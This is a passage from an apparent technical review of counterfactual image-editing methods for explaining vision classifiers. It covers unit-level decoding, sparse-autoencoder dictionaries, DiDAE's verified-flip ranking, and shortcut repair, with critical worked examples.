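Nobody can watch thousands of animations for many images, so Wehrheim and colleagues automated the comparison in two ways. The first uses PUMP, a method that finds matching points in two images. They use the matches to estimate and undo any overall shift, rotation or change of size. A second round of matching then shows which parts have moved relative to the rest, such as ears that have grown longer.

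Overall movements can also be informative. For example, raising unit 278 tended to move the dog towards the lower right, which is odd because pooling discards most information about position. The network may still detect position from the edges of the image, or the unit may respond to something that often occurred with that position in the generated images.

The second comparison measures nine parts of the dog: nose, snout, eyes, ears, tongue, head, body, legs and tail. A small network learns to outline them from the generator's internal activations, using only five hand-labelled images per class. The method measures each part's area, brightness and entropy (how uneven the surface looks), and fits an ellipse to the part to get its elongation and angle. This gives 45 measurements per image.

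To see whether a unit affects one part or many, they take the median change in each part over 100 images and calculate a sparsity score, using a formula from Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*:

s = (√k − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√k − 1)

Here x lists the k changes, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 if only one entry changes and 0 if all change equally. For the areas of the nine parts, k = 9 and √k = 3. If the ears change by 4, the snout by 3 and nothing else changes, the score is (3 − 7/5) / 2 = 0.8.

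| Change in area | Sparsity |
|---|---|
| Ears 4, all others 0 | 1.00 |
| Ears 4, snout 3, all others 0 | 0.80 |
| Ears 4, snout 3, all others 1 | 0.26 |
| All nine parts 4 | 0.00 |

The third row shows how strongly small changes elsewhere lower the score. Some of these changes may be side effects of the outlines, since ears that grow over the head reduce its visible area. The score also doesn't depend on the overall size of the effect. Changes of 0.04 and 0.03 score the same 0.8 as changes of 4 and 3, so a unit with hardly any visible effect can still score high.

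A high score is weak evidence that a unit is disentangled, because the measurements cover only the dog and don't include hue. A unit that lengthens the ears and turns the background from grass to carpet could score 1. A unit that lengthens the ears in every image and the tail in 40 of the 100 could also score 1, because the median change in the tail would be zero.

### What the single units showed

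For five dog breeds, Wehrheim and colleagues found a few units with very sparse effects and many more that affected several body parts. Some of the clearest units changed eye size, ear length or leg length. Units that changed the snout often also changed the ears and head, while leg and body changes were easier to separate.

They also asked how many units affect a given property. A few units accounted for most of the change in some properties of the tongue, while changes in properties of the head were spread over many units. For each kind of measurement, the effects of the 2,048 units followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, without a separate group of strong units. They conclude that the classifier may represent one feature through several units together, and their results suggest that few units have one clear visual meaning.

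Even when a unit has a clear meaning, that meaning may not hold for every class. In a repeat of the analysis with four kinds of fungi, one unit changed the size of the cap in three of them but mainly its colour in the fourth, the stinkhorn. If the same linear link was used for all four, changing the unit moved the code in the same direction each time, so the difference came from the generator. Under the same condition, differences in sparsity between dog breeds also came from the generator, apart from any effect of how far each unit was moved.

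The decoded images were given to the whole classifier to measure how much the probability of the original class changed. A unit counted as class-relevant if the average change over 100 images was more than 0.15. Most breeds had some class-relevant units of their own, and a few units were relevant to several breeds. The unit shared by the most breeds affected visible features such as colour and snout length, and changing it could flip the predicted breed. Unit 1113 was highly relevant for Chihuahuas but not for Weimaraners.

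No single unit reached the threshold for the Border Collie, which Wehrheim and colleagues interpret as robustness. That may be right, but the classifier's initial confidence also affects the result. With two classes, an image that starts at a probability of 88% has a lead of 2 points in the scores, and losing 1 point lowers its probability by 0.15. An image that starts at 99.9% has a lead of about 7 points and must lose about 5.3 for the same drop. A unit that takes 2 points from both images would count as relevant only for the first. Comparing scores instead of probabilities would avoid this problem.

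Averaging can also hide strong effects. A unit that lowers the probability by 0.9 in 10 of the 100 images and has no effect in the others has an average effect of 0.09. The supplement shows that a unit's effect can differ a lot between images of the same breed.

The test usefully measures the effect of the visible change, because it uses the decoded image. But the image may contain other changes that the link or the generator added. Wehrheim and colleagues do not report whether re-encoding the image showed that the chosen unit had changed as requested and the others had stayed the same, so the single-unit flips were observed after decoding but not verified as the effect of that unit alone. They could be checked against the head's weights, which give the exact effect of changing only that unit. If the decoded image changes the scores much more than that, other units must have contributed.

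### From a Pug to a Chihuahua

Wehrheim and colleagues also used the link to decode edits to many units at once. To move an image from its original class s to a target class t, they searched for a change Δ to the feature vector that makes this sum small:

−o_t(z + Δ) + 0.6 · o_s(z + Δ) − 10 · cos(c, c′)

The functions o_t and o_s are the head's scores for the two classes, and c and c′ are the generator codes of the original and edited vectors. The cosine is 1 when the codes point in the same direction, so the last term is meant to keep the animal recognisable. The search starts from a random Δ and stops when the classifier assigns the decoded image to the target class, or after 2,000 steps.

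This objective doesn't necessarily give the shortest edit, because it doesn't penalize the length of Δ and the cosine doesn't change when the code is only scaled up. Some edits to the feature vector also leave the code unchanged, because the code has only 512 numbers and the feature vector has 2,048. These edits can improve the head's scores without changing the cosine or the decoded image. The head's decision may therefore change well before the decoded image does.

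Different random starts also led to different edits for the same image and target class, so another path may change other parts of the dog.

In the main example, the path led from a Pug to a Chihuahua. The area of the ears grew steadily along the whole path, while their brightness levelled off after the boundary. On a path from a Border Collie to a Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the boundary. In both cases, the probability of "Chihuahua" rose abruptly at the boundary, although the images just before and after it looked the same.

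When a smooth path of images runs from one class to another in small enough steps, two neighbouring images must look the same but receive different labels. This is true for any classifier, even one that uses exactly the features people use. Such a pair is therefore not enough to conclude that the classifier reacted to something invisible, as it does with an adversarial example.

The abrupt rise in probability is not surprising either. Along a straight path in feature space, the margin between the two classes changes at a constant rate, and the softmax function turns this into an S-shaped curve. Suppose there are only two classes and the margin rises by 3 points with each image. A step from −4.5 to −1.5 raises the target probability from 1% to 18%, and the next step, to +1.5, raises it to 82%, even though the feature vector moves equally far both times. The probability can therefore jump without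 a sudden change in the features, though the decoded images may not follow this curve exactly.

The decision depends on everything that has changed since the start, so comparing only the pair of images at the boundary does not explain it. It would be more useful to know which breed people see at that point. If most people still see a Pug, the classifier and people place the boundary between breeds differently. Wehrheim and colleagues did not test this.

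The measurements show which visible properties changed along the way, in much more detail than a heat map could. But these changes all happened together, so we can't tell which of them affected the classifier's decision. The growing ears may have moved the decision, or they may have just accompanied the other changes. Changing only the ears and running the classifier again would help to settle this.

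### Real photographs and vision transformers

The analyses in *Linking in Style* use only generated images, so they can't show anything the generator cannot draw. For ResNet-50, the link was also trained only on images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it may be unreliable for explaining mistakes. The classes in each analysis were similar to one another, and Wehrheim and colleagues expect that a more varied set would shift the results towards coarser features. They also say that the method doesn't extend to vision transformers, whose features describe separate regions of the image, which the generator's code does not separate.

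Later decoders have removed some of these limits, but they usually do not examine single units. For example, the diffusion decoders by Neukirch and colleagues work on real photographs and on a transformer, but they show changes to components of the feature maps rather than to single units.

*Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) decodes individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between image regions. The method takes random noise as the input image and pushes one head's output strongly towards its value for a real photograph. It holds all later heads and processing blocks at their values for the noise image, so that only the chosen head's direct effect remains, and decodes the result with a diffusion model.

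To test the pictures, they pasted an object, such as a flower, onto photographs and used a separate model to find the attention heads whose decoded pictures showed it. Removing those heads moved the network's output back towards its output for the original photograph, and did so more than removing the same number of heads at random. This is evidence that the heads found using the pictures carried information about the object. But the study used only eight photographs, and it tested a general-purpose image encoder, not a classifier. An attention head is also a much larger component than a unit, because it outputs a whole vector.

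*DEXTER* (2025) visualises single units of a classifier without a link. It adjusts the text prompt of a diffusion model until the generated image activates the chosen unit as strongly as possible. The image shows something the unit responds to, but with no original to compare it with, it doesn't show how changing the unit would alter a particular photograph. For a mixed unit, a single image may also show only one of its meanings.

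### Splitting units or replacing them with directions

One response to mixed units is to split them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) replaces a mixed filter with several filters that each respond to one of its concepts. *DUNE* (2026) identifies which units in the previous layer drive the mixed unit on different images, then divides the incoming weights among new sub-units. The sub-units' activations add up exactly to the original activation, so the classifier's output doesn't change. If a unit's value of 1.5 came from 0.9 for ears and 0.6 for fur, a researcher could change the two parts separately. But a decoder trained on the original units would still receive only their sum, so equal increases in the ear part and the fur part would give it the same input.

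The other response is to replace units with directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely the images that most strongly activate a unit or direction resemble each other. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, the images were more alike for directions found by clustering the feature vectors than for single units. Early layers mostly detect simple patterns, so this is weak evidence about the final feature vector.

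Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared units and directions across many layers in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. People saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or a direction, then chose which of two new images shared the pattern. When the test controlled for object category, they chose correctly more often for directions than for units (85.1% versus 76.2% for ResNet-50, and 81.5% versus 77.1% for VGG-16). The advantage increased with depth, which suggests that single units are a particularly poor choice in the last layers, where counterfactual edits are usually made.

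The directions influenced the classifiers' decisions about as much as the units did, so a difference in importance does not explain why the directions were clearer. Colin and colleagues also applied Hoyer's formula to the directions, where a score of 1 means a direction consists of a single unit. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16, so a typical direction in either network combines many units. They interpret ResNet-50's lower average as a sign that it has more superposition. ResNet-50 is also the main classifier in *Linking in Style*.

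The accuracy figures probably make both units and directions look more meaningful than they are. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) found that people scored 60.0% on an older version of the test for ResNet-50 even when the example images told them almost nothing about the unit. The case for directions also depends on how researchers find them and measure their clarity. Sparse autoencoders are now a popular way to find them, but *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) found that the standard interpretability measures for their directions do not correlate with one another.

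## Changing directions from a learned dictionary

Suppose a network represents blond hair as the direction (0.8, 0.6) and heavy makeup as (0.6, 0.8). Raising the first unit by 1 has the same effect as adding 2.86 times the blond hair direction and subtracting 2.14 times the makeup direction. Moving along (0.8, 0.6) adds blond hair without changing makeup. When a network spreads features over several units like this, it is better to edit a direction than a unit, if we can find the direction.

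A dictionary is a set of such directions. It describes each feature vector as the average vector z̄ plus some amount of each direction:

z ≈ z̄ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

Each direction v_k has length 1, and its coefficient c_k is the amount.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared learned directions with single units in all 40 layers of DINOv2. They recorded which ImageNet classes activated each direction and found the smallest category in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, that contained all those classes. Each direction's score is the share of the category's classes that activated it. For example, a direction active for three of the four classes in its category scores 0.75.

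Of 491,520 learned directions, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 units. At the learned directions' rate, about 60 units would have scored that high, so the smaller number of units does not explain the gap. Some of the clearest directions in layer 36 matched whales, warships and woodwind instruments. The score probably favours sparse directions, though, because directions score higher when they are inactive for most classes, and ordinary units are seldom completely inactive. Only about one learned direction in a thousand scored above 0.99, so much of a dictionary does not match a category of this kind.

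### A forerunner from 2020

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, also wanted to edit one concept at a time, but they did not assume that a concept is a straight line in feature space. They trained an invertible network T that translates a frozen model's feature vector into a new vector of the same length, divided into blocks. One block might represent the digit in the picture and another its colour, while a leftover block holds everything else. Replacing one block and running T backwards gives an edited feature vector.

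T learns from pairs of images that share a concept, such as two pictures of the same kind of animal. Training makes the block for the shared concept similar within each pair and all other blocks independent. If no suitable pairs exist, a user can draw two sketches, such as one with round curves and one with angular ones. A style transfer program then redraws the training images in both styles to produce as many pairs as needed.

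Esser and colleagues decoded edited vectors into images only for autoencoders, which come with a decoder. In one test, they moved the vectors of faces along the average difference between vectors for people with and without beards. In three of the four examples, the person's apparent gender changed too, which they attribute to the correlation between beards and gender in the data.

For classifiers, they measured only how the output changed. Random changes to the colour block hardly affected a classifier of coloured digits, but changes to the digit block did affect it. A ResNet-50 trained on animal faces responded to roundness but not to shades of grey. Given the beard example, images of the roundness edits would have been useful, because the edits may have changed more than roundness.

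### Three ways to build a dictionary

Bender and colleagues' Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder (DiDAE) combines a frozen encoder, a diffusion decoder and a dictionary. Any of three procedures can produce the dictionary. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) introduced the method in January, and the full version followed in October.

Procrustes alignment needs labels. Let each row of the matrix Z be the feature vector of one training image, minus the average vector, and let the same row of S hold that image's labels, such as blond hair and male. The directions are the columns of the matrix Ω that solves

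minimise ‖ZΩ − S‖², subject to ΩᵀΩ = I

The condition makes the directions perpendicular, so the coefficients are dot products and changing one does not change the others. The solution can be computed in a single step from the singular value decomposition ZᵀS = UΣVᵀ, which gives Ω = UVᵀ. But real features need not be perpendicular. The blond hair and makeup directions above are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.96, so no perpendicular pair could match both.

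When there are no labels, the singular value decomposition of Z gives the directions along which the feature vectors vary most. Bender and colleagues tried this on Square, a synthetic dataset of small squares that differ in position, brightness and background brightness. The decomposition found the two kinds of brightness but mixed horizontal with vertical position. The squares vary about as much horizontally as vertically, so two diagonal axes describe the variation as well as a horizontal and a vertical axis do.

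Neither procedure can produce more directions than there are units. A sparse autoencoder can, because it uses only a few directions for each image. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give a common form:

c = max(0, A(z − d) + a)

ẑ = Vc + d

The columns of V are the directions, c lists their coefficients and ẑ is the reconstructed feature vector. Training adjusts A, V, a and d to minimise ‖z − ẑ‖² + λΣc_k, where the second term pushes most coefficients to zero. Other versions keep only the K largest coefficients.

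Bender and colleagues tested the idea on images that each showed a few of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. Their encoder had only 512 units, so it could not give every number its own unit. Setting one coefficient to zero and decoding the result removed one number and left its neighbours in place. This shows that a sparse autoencoder can separate overlapping features. It does not show how reliably, because they had trained the encoder to recognise exactly these numbers and kept an edited image only if re-encoding showed that the chosen coefficient alone had switched off.

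For photographs, they used a public sparse autoencoder with 6,144 directions for CLIP's 768-number vectors.

### How DiDAE edits an image

DiDAE changes one coefficient from c_k to c′_k, which moves the feature vector along one direction:

z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k)v_k

The decoder then combines z′ with the photograph's leftover code. The method finds this code with one inversion per photograph and reuses it for every direction.

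The right distance to move is less obvious. In the January version, Bender and Morik either reversed the coefficient's sign or moved until the margin between the two classes had reversed. The second rule divides by wᵀv_k, the change in the margin per unit of distance, so it makes the largest edits along the directions that least affect the margin. Reversing a margin of −3 when wᵀv_k is 0.1 would require moving 60 units, far outside the decoder's training data.

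The October version moves the coefficient to the lowest or highest value observed on a set of validation images. This prevents implausible values of that coefficient, but its combination with the other coefficients may still be unlike any photograph. The edit also goes to that limit even when the decision boundary is much closer, so DiDAE's images don't show the smallest change that flips the decision. A single odd validation image can also determine how far every edit goes.

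Choosing between the lowest and the highest value requires knowing which way the classifier would respond. The classifier may compute its own features from the pixels, in which case the dictionary's directions do not exist inside it. Bender and colleagues therefore fit a linear copy of the classifier, P(z) = wᵀz + b, to the encoder's feature vectors, using least squares to match the classifier's margin on the training images.

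Suppose the copy gives a margin of −3 and a direction has an effect of 1.5. The direction's coefficient must rise by 2 to reach the boundary. If the coefficient is now 0.5 and its highest observed value is 3, the edit raises it by 2.5 and the margin becomes 0.75, so the prediction flips in feature space. If the highest observed value is 2, the margin only reaches −0.75 and the prediction doesn't flip. In DiDAE, a flip in feature space is only a prediction by the copy. It would be exact if the edit used the classifier's own feature vector and head.

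In a large sparse dictionary, changing a single coefficient within its observed range is often not enough to reach the decision boundary. In that case, a pair edit lowers one coefficient to its minimum and raises another to its maximum. For a classifier that separates crocodiles from lizards, some pair edits replaced the rocks behind a lizard with grass and left the lizard unchanged. If such an edit flips the decision, the rocks, the grass or both could be responsible, and only making each of the two edits separately could distinguish these cases.

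### Ranking directions by verified flips

People usually interpret a sparse autoencoder's directions by looking at the images that activate them most. This does not reveal whether a particular classifier uses them. Bender and colleagues instead rank the directions by how often editing them changes the classifier's decision:

1. They fit the linear copy to the dictionary's coefficients instead of the raw feature vector, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. If aᵢ lists the coefficients of image i and yᵢ is the classifier's margin, the fit minimises the average of (βᵀaᵢ + b − yᵢ)² plus λΣ|β_k|. Directions with a nonzero weight β_k become candidates.
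2. For every image and candidate, they calculate whether moving the coefficient to its limit would flip the copy's decision.
3. They decode every edit that passes and give the image to the real classifier.
4. If the real classifier's decision changes and re-encoding shows that the coefficient moved as requested, the candidate gains one verified flip.

The penalty in the first step makes the list short, but it can also drop a direction that matters. When two directions nearly always occur together, this kind of fit tends to keep only one. The ranking is therefore more useful for confirming that a classifier responds to something than for ruling anything out.

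Bender and colleagues tested the ranking on a shortcut they had built into the training data. Fireboats in ImageNet often spray jets of water, and earlier research had found that classifiers rely on the jets. A classifier trained on all the fireboat and lifeboat photographs was nearly perfect, so there was nothing to repair. They then removed training images until the dictionary's water-jet direction was active in every remaining fireboat photograph and in no lifeboat photograph.

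| Direction | Flips in feature space | Flips after decoding | Verified flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water jet | 444 | 109 | 92 |
| "Hertfordshire" | 309 | Not given | 4 |

The water jet ranked first. Another direction, which an automatic naming method labeled "Hertfordshire", came second by number of flips in feature space, with more than two-thirds as many as the water jet. But only 1.3% of its flips were verified, compared with 21% for the water jet. Someone who looked only at the copy's predictions would have thought "Hertfordshire" was a major influence.

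The last check is weak by itself because even a tiny movement in the right direction passes, so random movement would pass about half the time. The water jet passed in 84% of cases, clearly better than chance, but most of the filtering happened earlier, when the real classifier classified the decoded images.

Low numbers in the last column are hard to interpret. "Hertfordshire" may have a low number because the classifier does not use it or because the decoder cannot draw it. Either would produce many predicted flips and few verified ones. The ranking therefore favours features that the decoder renders well, and a low position is not evidence that the classifier does not use a feature.

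The test was also easier than a real search because Bender and colleagues planted the shortcut using a dictionary direction, so they knew that one direction would match it exactly. A natural shortcut might be spread over ten directions, none of which flips many decisions alone.

### The rail tracks

The freight-car classifier is a more realistic case, because Bender and colleagues trained it on ordinary ImageNet photographs without planting anything. The direction most active on these photographs was "trains", which doesn't help distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. Only four of the 6,144 directions produced any verified flips. "Bin" produced the most, followed by "tracks" (40), "graffiti" and "travelling".

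The directions' names were often misleading. The first author judged the directions from pairs of images and accepted "bin" and "travelling" as legitimate evidence because raising or lowering them changed the body of the car. Graffiti was already known to be a shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks were a new one. Their direction stood for a central view down a receding track rather than for rails in general, and the decoded images were often classified as freight cars even though they contained no car.

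This last detail makes the finding less clear. The classifier has only two possible answers, so it must give one of them even for an empty track. If an edit turns a passenger car into an empty track, the decision may change because the track appeared or because the car disappeared. Adding a receding track while keeping the car would separate the two explanations.

The ordinary photographs show little harm from the shortcut. Among those with tracks, the classifier got 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars wrong. After retraining to remove the shortcut, average accuracy over the four groups (both kinds of car, with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. If these counts come from the same test images, correcting the one freight car error alone would have raised the average by 0.9 points, slightly more than the whole improvement. The 40 verified flips are decent evidence that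 the classifier responds to this kind of scene, but the accuracy figures provide almost no further evidence.

Bender and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet is difficult for their method. Far fewer flips in feature space persist after decoding than on faces or squares, and many edits recompose the whole scene. They suspect, but have not tested, that the variety of the photographs is the cause. On this explanation, a straight move in feature space leads from one face to another because faces are broadly similar, but a straight move between two very different scenes may pass through vectors that match no photograph.

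Another limit is that the dictionary describes CLIP features, while the freight-car classifier uses DINOv3 features. The two encoders may not represent the same things, and a shortcut that only DINOv3 represents would be missing from the ranking. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP direction that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana. The closest direction they found in DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, responded mostly to lamps, though they looked at only a few such examples.

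### Comparison with other methods

Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with five methods on three datasets. DiME, ACE, FastDiME and SCE use the classifier's gradients to guide a diffusion model. DAE, like DiDAE, needs no gradients, but it trains its encoder together with its decoder and has only one direction per classifier. Each method explained a ResNet-18 trained on data with a strong shortcut:

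- On Square, the task is the brightness of the square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- On the face dataset CelebA, the task is blond hair, and the shortcut is whether the person is male.
- On Camelyon17, a set of microscope images, the task is to detect tumours, and the shortcut is the hospital, which affects the staining.

One of their two main measures, the non-adversarial flip rate, is the share of original images whose edited version flips the predictions of both the classifier and a second network, which they had trained separately to imitate the classifier. If the edited images flip the classifier's prediction for 70 of 100 originals, and 58 of these also flip the second network's, the rate is 58%. The second network serves the same purpose as Hvilshøj and colleagues' oracle, though an adversarial change that flips both networks' predictions still counts toward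 the rate.

Gain measures how much the counterfactual images help when they serve as training data to repair the classifier. It uses average group accuracy, A, which weights every combination of class and shortcut equally:

Gain = 100 × (A_after − A_before) / (1 − A_before)

A Gain of 50 means that retraining halved the error. For the freight cars, retraining reduced the 3.6% error by 0.8 points, or about a fifth, so the Gain was 21.6.

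| Method | Flip rate, Square | Flip rate, faces | Flip rate, tissue | Gain, Square | Gain, faces | Gain, tissue | Images per second, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.0 | 53.6 | 41.8 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| DiME | 8.0 | 19.5 | 49.5 | 69.1 | 16.0 | −3.9 | 0.02 |
| ACE | 1.2 | 25.0 | 19.0 | 38.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 0.03 |
| FastDiME | 6.9 | 8.4 | 34.6 | 66.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 1.5 |
| SCE | 92.1 | 96.5 | 43.0 | 90.6 | 23.4 | 22.2 | 0.02 |
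| DiDAE | 81.9 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 14.3 |

DiDAE's speed is its clearest advantage. On Square it made 47.8 images per second, about 2,400 times as many as SCE. On tissue it was only 17 times as fast as SCE and slightly slower than FastDiME. These speeds exclude training an image generator, which Bender and colleagues describe as similarly demanding for all the methods.

SCE did better on several measures. On Square, it had the higher flip rate and Gain, its flips transferred to the second network more often, and its two attempts per image differed more. Its flips also transferred more often on faces (96.5% against 82.7%) and tissue (78.9% against 61.7%). SCE separates features by their location in the image, which suits Square because the square and the background occupy different areas.

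DiDAE's flip rate on faces is lower partly because it edits one feature at a time. The classifier relied about equally on hair colour and gender. When an edit changes only the hair, the gender still supports the original class, and Bender and colleagues describe the outcome as close to a coin toss. Changing both features flips the decision more reliably but explains less about what the classifier relies on.

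They give most weight to Gain, since training on edits that only fool the networks should not improve a classifier. DiDAE had higher Gain than SCE on both faces and tissue, but its dictionary for faces consisted of two directions that Procrustes alignment had fitted to the labels "blond hair" and "male", which are exactly the task and the shortcut. The face result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work when nobody knows the shortcut. Tissue is the fairer comparison because the dictionary was a sparse autoencoder trained without labels. DiDAE's Gain on tissue was 35.0, with a standard deviation of 10.0 over four runs, against 22.2 in SCE's only run. This favours DiDAE but is far from conclusive.

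The result on faces also depends on the decoder. In the single run Bender and colleagues used to compare components, DiDAE's Gain was 32.7 with edit-friendly inversion, 21.3 with DDIM inversion, and 18.3 with a different decoder. The last two are below SCE's 23.4. On Square, DDIM inversion gave a higher Gain than edit-friendly inversion, 88.6 compared with 79.2. In the January version, which used DDIM inversion throughout, SCE had a higher Gain than DiDAE on both datasets.

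### Repairing a classifier with counterfactual images

Gain comes from counterfactual knowledge distillation, in which a teacher looks at edited images that flip the classifier's decision and judges whether each edit changed the feature that defines the class. If it did, the new decision may be right, so the image is no use for the repair. If the edit changed only something irrelevant, the image is added to the training set with its original label. For example, if an edit turns a dark-haired man into a dark-haired woman and the classifier switches to "blond", the new image keeps the label "not blond". Bender and colleagues used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, and retrained each classifier once.

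In most experiments, the teacher was another classifier trained on data without the shortcut. Anyone who had such a classifier could simply use it, so a real user would need a different teacher. A more practical one is a person who looks at several pairs of images for each direction and gives one verdict that applies to all its images. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 100 images per direction, this reduces 3,000 decisions to 10. The person did as well as the classifier teacher on Square, with a Gain of 80.1 against 79.2, but clearly worse on faces, with 20.9 against 32.7. The directions for faces are less cleanly separated, so one verdict is wrong for some of the images it covers.

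The table shows average group accuracy before and after the repair. The first two rows come from the January version. In the other four, the ranking had found the directions.

| Task | Shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 91.9% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 74.3% | 78.3% |
| Presence of the number 128 | The number 713 | 74% | 87% |
| Crocodile or lizard | Surroundings | 57% | 64% |
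| Fireboat or lifeboat | Water jet | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| Freight or passenger car | View down a track | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The fireboat result is the most informative because accuracy improved mainly where the shortcut would cause errors. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. Extra training images of any kind might improve a classifier a little, but would be unlikely to produce this pattern. A good control for the other tasks would be to retrain on the same number of images edited along directions that the ranking had rejected.

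A simpler repair is to remove the unwanted direction from the feature vector and train a new head on what remains. This is called projection, and it sets the direction's coefficient to zero in every image. It works only for classifiers that are linear heads on the encoder's features. For these classifiers, projection reached a Gain of 53.4 on Square and 22.6 on faces, while training on counterfactual images reached 84.7 and 70.6. Counterfactual images also did better in the January version. On Square, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 87.6% with projection and to 92.4% with counterfactual images. On faces, it rose from 55.0% to 66.8% and 72.3%, respectively.

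Bender and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. Suppose an encoder stores the background brightness in two directions, both with a coefficient of 1. Projection sets the first to 0, but the new head can learn the same shortcut from the second. If the decoder instead produces a picture with a darker background, encoding that picture lowers both coefficients, so a head trained on such pictures learns to ignore both directions. Bender and Morik add that projection can remove useful information when the direction is not cleanly separated from the task. Both explanations are plausible, and projecting out several directions in turn, training a new head each time, would show how much of the difference comes from redundancy.

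Redundancy also complicates the edits. Changing only one of the two directions leaves a feature vector that encodes the background as both dark and bright. The decoder may still produce the bright background, in which case the edit fails to flip the decision even though the classifier depends on brightness.

### The same approach in cancer pathology

*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same procedure to microscope slides that are far too large to edit in one piece. The classifiers divide a slide into small tiles, encode each tile and combine the results, weighting some tiles more than others. Qin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 directions on 141 million tiles. They choose a direction associated with the target diagnosis, move the features of the most heavily weighted tiles towards it, and decode the edited features of each tile with a diffusion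 model. They then encode the new tiles and run the same classifier on them.

In one example, the strength of the edit increased while the edited area stayed fixed. At 40% of full strength, the direction's measured activation had risen from 0 to 2.29 and the probability of the target class from 0.021 to 0.999. At full strength, the activation reached 6.33, with hardly any further effect on the classifier. Reporting the size of the change, and not only its sign, shows that more than half of the full edit was unnecessary.

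Some tasks required editing far more of the tissue than others. For one change of growth pattern in prostate cancer, editing about 1% of the tiles raised the target probability above 0.9. Making a head and neck cancer look as if a papillomavirus had caused it required editing half the tiles to push the target probability past 0.5, and editing all of them raised it only to about 0.7. For the opposite change, editing half the tiles brought the target probability close to 1.

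Six pathologists judged the images without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred SCALE's images to those of the competing methods as more plausible tissue in 91.7% of comparisons, and judged 96.7% to be consistent with the target. DiDAE has had no blinded test of this kind, and Bender and colleagues list one as future work. The pathologists' approval shows that SCALE's images look like the intended disease, which makes sense because Qin and colleagues choose directions by their association with a diagnosis. That choice also makes the method less suited to finding shortcuts, since a stain or a scanner artefact would be tried only if its direction were among those most associated with a diagnosis.

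### Editing directions without decoding them

Several researchers edit dictionary directions in vision models without turning the result back into an image. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the final features of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, both of which sorted photographs into ten classes. The method then changes the classifier permanently by rescaling the weights of its head. To suppress a direction, it replaces the weight from unit j to class i with

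w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|d_j|)

Here d_j is the direction's entry for unit j, and α sets the strength. With the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) and α = 1, the three units keep 20%, 40% and 100% of their weight. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the direction instead. Weakening a direction this way scales down every unit that takes part in it, rather than moving the feature vector along the direction, so it also weakens any other feature that uses those units.

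In practice, the side effects were small. Suppressing the main direction for churches reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. In a photograph of a church and a golf ball, the same edit changed the classifier's answer from "church" to "golf ball". Suppressing another direction, which responded to towers, lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches. Flovik's explanation is that some old petrol pumps look like columns, while churches have other recognisable features, such as stained glass.

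Flovik also calculates how strong the suppression must be to reduce a class's score, excluding its constant term, to zero. A low value suggests that the class depends heavily on one direction. The value only roughly indicates when the decision changes, because another class can have the highest score well before this one reaches zero. This happened more in the transformer than in the ResNet.

Stevens and colleagues edit the features inside a transformer without changing its weights. They first record the part of each vector that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, then change a coefficient and add the missing part back. Everything except the change cancels out, so the result is z + (c′_k − c_k)v_k, the same edit that DiDAE makes, but applied separately to each patch of the image. The rest of the network then runs on the edited features. When they suppressed a direction for blue feathers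 in a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another network, which labels every part of a scene, suppressing a direction for sand changed the sand's labels to "earth" and "water" and left the other labels mostly unchanged.

These edits involve no decoder, so they avoid false completion, and the network's response to them is exact. But it is hard to know what an edit means. Flovik illustrates a direction with heat maps and with synthetic images that activate it strongly, Stevens and colleagues use real photographs that do so, and Olson and colleagues use maps of the relevant regions. These show what activates a direction, but not what a particular photograph would look like after the edit. The blue feathers direction might also respond to the blue jay's crest or to the black bars on its wings, and suppressing it would then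 remove those too. Recolouring the feathers in the photograph and running the classifier again would show whether changing their colour alone is enough to change the answer.

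## Editing a generator's code instead of the classifier's features

Dictionary methods edit the features of a classifier, or of an encoder used in its place. Another large family of methods instead edits the internal code of an image generator, which then produces an image from the edited code. These methods use the classifier only to evaluate or guide the result.

### Generator code and classifier features

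When a feature vector is edited from z to z′, the classifier's head can classify z′ before any image is decoded. Editing a generator changes its code from c to c′ instead. The generator G then produces an image x′ = G(c′), and the whole classifier runs on x′. Because this method doesn't edit the features, there is no flip in feature space to test for, and the first available test is whether the prediction flips after decoding.

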